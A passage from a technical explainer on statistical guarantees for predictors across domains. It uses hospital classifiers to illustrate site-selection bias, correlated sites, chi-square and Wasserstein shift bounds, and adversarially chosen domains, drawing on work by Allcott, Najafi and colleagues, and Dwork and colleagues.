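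The definition of a domain matters as much as the choice of population. Suppose every hospital has an error rate of 0.12 in three quarters of the year and 0.28 in the winter quarter, when its patients differ. If the quarters are equally busy, its annual rate is 0.16. All hospitals then meet a threshold of t = 0.2, but only 75% of hospital-quarters do. A hospital that reviews its performance annually might accept the first figure, but its winter patients would care about the second. Investigators can settle such choices only by looking at how people will use the predictor, and they should do so before the tests so that they can't pick whichever definition gives the best certificate.

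### Related domains

If a lottery picks the hospitals from a fixed register, each draw is independent of the others, even if the hospitals share the funders and service providers that made Eastwood and colleagues doubt independence. If half the register belongs to one chain, about half the sample will tend to come from that chain.

The guarantee weakens when investigators recruit related hospitals together. Suppose the 30 hospitals came from six randomly chosen chains of five, and hospitals in a chain are so alike that the classifier passes in all of them or in none. The study then has six independent results instead of 30, so with 95% confidence the highest observed error rate is an upper bound for at least 60.7% of hospitals (0.05^(1/6)), instead of 90.5%.

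Partial similarity has a smaller effect. If the correlation between failures at two hospitals in the same chain is ρ, and each chain supplies c hospitals, the observed failure fraction is as variable as it would be with

m / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

independent hospitals. For ρ = 0.5 and c = 5, this effective number is 10. It does not carry over directly to a certificate based on the maximum. If each chain has an even chance of running all its hospitals identically, and otherwise its hospitals are as varied as unrelated ones, then ρ is again 0.5, but the maximum covers 82.7% of hospitals. Sixteen independent hospitals would give about the same result.

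An investigator who knows the chains can treat each one as a domain, or test one random hospital from each, and state the guarantee for chains. Unknown ties are harder to correct for. For example, thirty hospitals with different owners may all buy their image software from two companies without anyone having recorded it. A lottery removes this problem for the current population, but it does not protect against a later change that affects many hospitals at once, such as an update from one of those companies, because that alters Q itself.

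### Sites that volunteer

Hospitals seldom enter a study at random. They volunteer, or investigators approach the ones with good records. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured the effect of such selection in a programme run by Opower, a company that mails households energy-saving tips and comparisons of their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, Opower had run 111 randomised trials at 58 US electric utilities, with 8.6 million households.

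Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101, adjusting for differences between the households. The predictions still overstated the average effect by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of energy use. Press reports at the time put the savings at around 2%. For a national programme, the error would equal $560 million to $920 million of electricity at retail prices.

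These are treatment effects (differences in energy use between households that did and did not receive the mailings), not a predictor's error rates, and the study compares averages instead of proportions. It is still direct evidence that early sites can differ from later ones in ways that affect the result.

Several causes contributed. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with heavy users of electricity, who had more to save, and extended the programme to other customers later. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait for early results before adopting the programme, and their own results were weaker. Allcott also found signs of selection on unrecorded characteristics, and concludes that even 111 trials may not be enough for an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

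Something similar could happen with hospitals. In Allcott's data, 1,722 of 4,653 US hospitals had hosted a drug trial. Those hospitals were larger than the rest, performed more surgery and were more often in cities. They had lower death rates from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, but more of their patients acquired new conditions during their stay. In the 1990s, two trials of an operation on the carotid artery accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials, and a later study found significantly higher mortality at hospitals that had not taken part.

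Testing more volunteer hospitals does not remove the bias. Suppose the classifier's risk exceeds the threshold at 10% of all hospitals, and those hospitals are a third as likely as the others to join a study. They would then make up 3.6% of the hospitals that join, and testing more volunteers would bring the estimate closer to 3.6%, not 10%. A study of 30 hospitals would have about a 34% chance of including none where the classifier fails, compared with 4% under random sampling.

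Investigators can correct for selection if they can put an upper limit on its strength. If passing hospitals are at most three times as likely to join as failing ones, the odds of failure among all hospitals are at most three times the odds among volunteers. The 9.5% bound on the failure rate from the 30 hospitals then becomes 24%. The factor of three has to come from knowledge of why hospitals join.

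Choosing hospitals by lottery is the better remedy, provided those chosen agree to take part. Allcott describes a 1980s US evaluation of job training in which the organisers approached 200 sites and 16 agreed.

The third premise, that the new domain comes from the same Q as the training domains, may fail even in research benchmarks. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including the camera-trap pictures used to test EQRM. If the test domains are harder than the training domains, as Eastwood and colleagues suspected, a risk quantile estimated from the training cameras is too low for the test cameras, no matter how many cameras there are.

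### A new population at a stated distance from the old one

Najafi and colleagues allow the new domain to come from a different meta-distribution, Q′, and their guarantee covers every Q′ within a stated distance of Q. In their example, a developer can test an app only on users in Hong Kong but hopes to release it in New York, where the users come from Q′.

One family of distances, the f-divergences, measures how far the new population changes the frequencies of kinds of domain that the old one already contains. The chi-square divergence belongs to this family and is simple enough to work out by hand. Let w(D) be the factor by which domain D becomes more or less common, so that w averages 1 under Q. The divergence is

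χ² = E_Q[(w(D) − 1)²].

Let I(D) be 1 if the predictor's risk in D exceeds t and 0 otherwise, and let p be the fraction of failing domains under Q. Since w − 1 averages zero, the fraction in the new population is

p′ = E_Q[w I] = p + E_Q[(w − 1)(I − p)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most the square root of E_Q[(w − 1)²] × E_Q[(I − p)²]. The first factor is χ² and the second is the variance of I, which is p(1−p). Therefore

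p′ ≤ p + √(χ² p(1 − p)).

If the predictor fails in 5% of the old domains and χ² is 0.5, it fails in at most 0.05 + √0.02375, or about 20%, of the new ones. The failure rate reaches this bound when failing domains become about four times as common and the others about 16% less common.

Suppose rural hospitals make up 20% of the old population. Raising their share to 48% without changing the mix within each type gives a chi-square divergence of 0.5. The table shows the highest possible failure fraction in the new population for several divergences.

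| Failures in the old population | χ² = 0.1 | χ² = 0.5 | χ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 11.9% | 20.4% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 31.2% | 40.0% |

Investigators do not know p, but they can use an upper confidence bound in its place. For the 30 hospitals, p is at most 9.5% with 95% confidence, so at χ² = 0.5 the failure fraction is at most 30%. The certified share of hospitals therefore falls from 90.5% to about 70%. Certifying 90% after such a shift requires p to be at most 1.5%, which takes 202 hospitals without a failure instead of the 29 needed without a shift.

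### The reweighting bound

Najafi and colleagues apply the same idea directly to the measured risks. Their theorem gives each observed domain a weight w_i and looks for the least favourable weights:

maximise (1/m) Σ w_i × 1[R̂_i ≥ t − a_i] over w_1, …, w_m,

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a_i corrects for the finite sample in domain i, as in their bound without a shift. The weights must lie between 0 and a cap, average about 1, and have a divergence of at most the stated radius r, plus a small allowance for sampling error. The maximum, plus a term of order √(log(m/δ)/m), bounds the fraction of new domains with a risk of t or more. With confidence 1−δ, this holds for every threshold at once.

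The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it quickly. Each client reports its average loss once, and the company does the reweighting. A parallel theorem bounds the average risk.

An older approach adds a fixed penalty to the average risk. The penalty depends on the distance between the populations and on the class of predictors, but not on how stable the chosen predictor is. Reweighting takes stability into account, because if a predictor has the same risk in every domain, no choice of weights can raise its average. As m and the number of examples per domain grow, the bound approaches the highest risk that a permitted shift can cause, so no smaller bound would be valid in the limit.

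With 30 hospitals, the theorem is less useful than the hand calculation because some of its terms have unspecified constants. Its proof also assumes the cap on how much more common any kind of domain can become, which the Cauchy–Schwarz argument does not. Limiting the divergence does not guarantee that cap. At χ² = 0.5, a kind of hospital that accounts for one in 10,000 hospitals in the old population can become about 70 times as common.

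Najafi and colleagues built two populations of clients from CIFAR-10 images, the first with mostly high-resolution images and the second with mostly low-resolution ones. Another pair of populations differed in how colourful the images were. The bounds computed from the first population held for the second and followed its risk distribution closely. But the researchers had created both populations and tried several radii, whereas a developer in Hong Kong would have to choose a radius without data from New York.

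### Kinds of domain that the old population lacks

Reweighting cannot give positive probability to a kind of domain that has zero probability under Q. If the new population includes hospitals with a scanner that no old hospital uses, no finite radius is large enough to include that population. The chi-square formula would be misleading here because at p = 0 it gives p′ = 0 for any radius, even though a classifier that never fails in the old population might always fail with the new scanner.

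For such cases, Najafi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They apply it at two levels. The distance between two hospitals is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of records. The distance between two populations of hospitals is the average distance between paired old and new hospitals, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. If every new hospital's images are slightly brighter than those of its old partner, the populations are close, even though no new hospital has exactly the same data as an old one.

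The bound requires more from each client. Client i must report R̂_i(b_i), the highest average loss that anyone could cause by moving its data a distance of at most b_i. The company then divides a total budget among the clients in the most damaging way:

maximise (1/m) Σ R̂_i(b_i), with the average of the b_i at most about r.

If a classifier tolerates small changes in brightness, its values of R̂_i(b_i) will be close to its ordinary risks, so its bound will be low. The company has to query each client repeatedly with different budgets, but it still never sees the data.

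This theorem covers only the average risk, so guaranteeing low risk at a given fraction of hospitals requires a weak conversion such as Markov's inequality. Najafi and colleagues leave the full risk distribution to future work. An analogous bound for it held in their experiments, but they have not proved it.

A cruder bound on proportions does follow if the risk cannot differ between two domains by more than L times the distance between them. Pair the new domains with old ones at the lowest cost. A new domain's risk can exceed t + s only if its partner's risk exceeds t or the distance between the two exceeds s/L. By Markov's inequality, distances above s/L occur in at most a fraction Lr/s of pairs, so

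Pr_{Q′}[R(f, D) > t + s] ≤ Pr_Q[R(f, D) > t] + Lr/s.

For L = 1, r = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the threshold rises by 0.1 and the failure fraction rises by up to ten percentage points. The condition generally fails for 0–1 loss, because a tiny change to an image can reverse a diagnosis.

### Who sets the radius

The radius r cannot be estimated from the observed hospitals, since it describes how they differ from untested ones. Najafi and colleagues treat r as known and warn that the certificates may give "a false sense of robustness" to people who have not checked the assumptions about the shift.

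Public statistics can give a lower bound on the chi-square divergence between the old and new populations. If a register shows that rural hospitals make up 20% of the old population and 48% of the new one, the divergence is at least 0.49. Other differences can only increase it, and the energy trials suggest that unrecorded differences can matter.

Investigators can also work backwards and report the largest shift for which the certificate still holds. For the 30 hospitals, the failure fraction stays at or below 20% as long as χ² is at most 0.13, which corresponds to a rise in the rural share from 20% to about 34%. A ministry may find it easier to judge whether such a rise is plausible than to choose a radius in the abstract.

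### Domains chosen by an adversary

In their 2026 paper, Dwork and colleagues want diagnostic tools built at well-funded research hospitals to work for rural patients, who are not a random sample of the patients those hospitals have seen. They let an adversary choose all the domains, both observed and new, instead of assuming that domains are drawn from a population. The result therefore holds for volunteers, for hospitals in one chain and for a new hospital unlike any of them.

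The only assumption is that some predictor f* in the class has a risk of at most t − g in every observed domain, where g is a positive margin. It may do badly in the new one. Call a predictor a survivor if its risk is at most t in all the observed domains. With confidence 1−δ, the learned predictor f̂ satisfies

R(f̂, D′) ≤ max R(f, D′) + s, over all survivors f,

for every possible new domain D′, where s is a small allowance. The comparison is with the worst survivor because the observed domains give no reason to prefer one survivor to another.

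Observing a hospital improves the guarantee for a new one only if it eliminates predictors that would do badly there. Consider the four predictors and three hospitals from the shattering example. At t = 0.3, only f₁ and f₂ have acceptable risks at hospital A. Their risks at hospital B are 0.12 and 0.40, so the best guarantee for B after seeing only A is a risk of at most 0.40 plus s. Seeing hospital C as well doesn't change this guarantee, because both predictors also do well there. If the learner has instead seen A and B, only f₁ remains, and the guarantee for C is its risk there, 0.10.

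### The amount of data required

For a class with VC dimension V, the total number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is, up to constants and logarithms,

(t/g²) × m × (V + log(1/δ)).

The proof that no learner can always succeed with less data uses a class in which every predictor except f* fails in exactly one observed hospital. Each of these hospitals has its own large group of predictors that fail there but do as well as f* in the others. Only data from that hospital can eliminate them, so the learner needs a substantial sample from every hospital. In the new domain, f* is always right and the other predictors are wrong half the time, so the learner must find f* itself.

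A learner that only has to do well in the observed domains needs far less data, because the total grows with m + V instead of m × V. It can combine several predictors, for example by majority vote. The combination need not belong to the class, so it may do well in all the observed hospitals without being a survivor. The smaller amount of data is also enough for the adversarial problem when the class contains all majority votes of its own predictors and t is more than twice t − g, the risk permitted for f*.

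In the relaxed version, a survivor may exceed t in a fraction φ of the observed domains, as in the earlier result for sampled domains. For φ between 1/m and 1/4, the number of labelled examples becomes

(t/g²) × (1/φ) × (V + log(1/δ)),

which no longer depends on m. For t = 0.2, g = 0.1, V = 70 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the strict version needs about 43,800 examples from 30 hospitals and 1.46 million from 1,000. At φ = 0.1 the relaxed version needs about 14,600 in both cases.

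Besides the random-batch algorithm described earlier, Dwork and colleagues use one that takes every group of hospitals whose size is one more than the permitted number of failures and pools the data within each group. A predictor that fails at more hospitals than permitted has an average risk above t in at least one group, while f* has an average risk of at most t − g in every group. The learner returns any predictor whose measured risk is below t − g/2 in every group.

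The saving comes with a weaker guarantee, because the relaxed version eliminates fewer predictors and the worst one left may be worse. The saving can also disappear when hospitals are related. If the 30 hospitals are six chains of five identical hospitals, a predictor that fails in one chain fails in five hospitals, so permitting four failures eliminates the same predictors as permitting none. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of repetition to prove that the relaxed version cannot save much compared with their formula.

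### A few labelled examples from the new domain

A rural hospital might have some labelled records of its own. Dwork and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a small sample of this kind does not reduce the amount of data needed from the other hospitals by more than a constant factor. The requirement persists until the local sample reaches a size of order

(V + log(1/δ))/s².

With that many records, the hospital could train a predictor without outside data. For V = 70, δ = 0.05 and s = 0.05, the expression is about 29,200. If the survivors make no errors in the new domain, s² becomes s and the figure falls to about 1,460. Below these sizes, local data can replace at most a modest part of the outside data on the hardest problems.

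The lower bound need not conflict with the results on prediction sets, where 20 or 30 local examples made the sets noticeably smaller. Those methods used the local data to estimate one or two numbers for rescaling a set or shifting a prediction, while the lower bound concerns choosing among an enormous number of candidate predictors in a class constructed to be difficult.

It also does not apply to testing a finished predictor. If the classifier makes 60 errors on 500 random patients at the 31st hospital, that hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the classifier's error rate there is at most about 0.15. The calculation does not involve V, Q or any other hospital.

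### When the promise is empty

The competitive guarantee sets no fixed limit on risk, and how much it guarantees depends on the survivors. If the 30 hospitals are identical, they eliminate no more predictors than one of them would. If the class contains a predictor that is right about their patients and wrong about every kind of patient they lack, that predictor survives. Its risk is 1 in a new hospital that has only patients of those missing kinds, so f̂ could be wrong about every patient there without violating the guarantee.

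The class of large neural networks is flexible enough to include many predictors of this sort, so the guarantee is probably empty for them whenever the new hospital has unfamiliar patients. It is most informative when the class of predictors is restricted and the hospitals are varied. Even the relaxed version gives no guarantee if bad records at one hospital mean that f* does not exist.

Nobody can calculate the worst survivor's risk without labelled data from the new hospital, but unlabelled records can sometimes show that it is high. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, one of two predictors is wrong whenever they disagree. If two survivors disagree on 40% of the new hospital's patients, at least one of them has an error rate of at least 20% there. Agreement is less informative, because all the survivors could be making the same mistakes.
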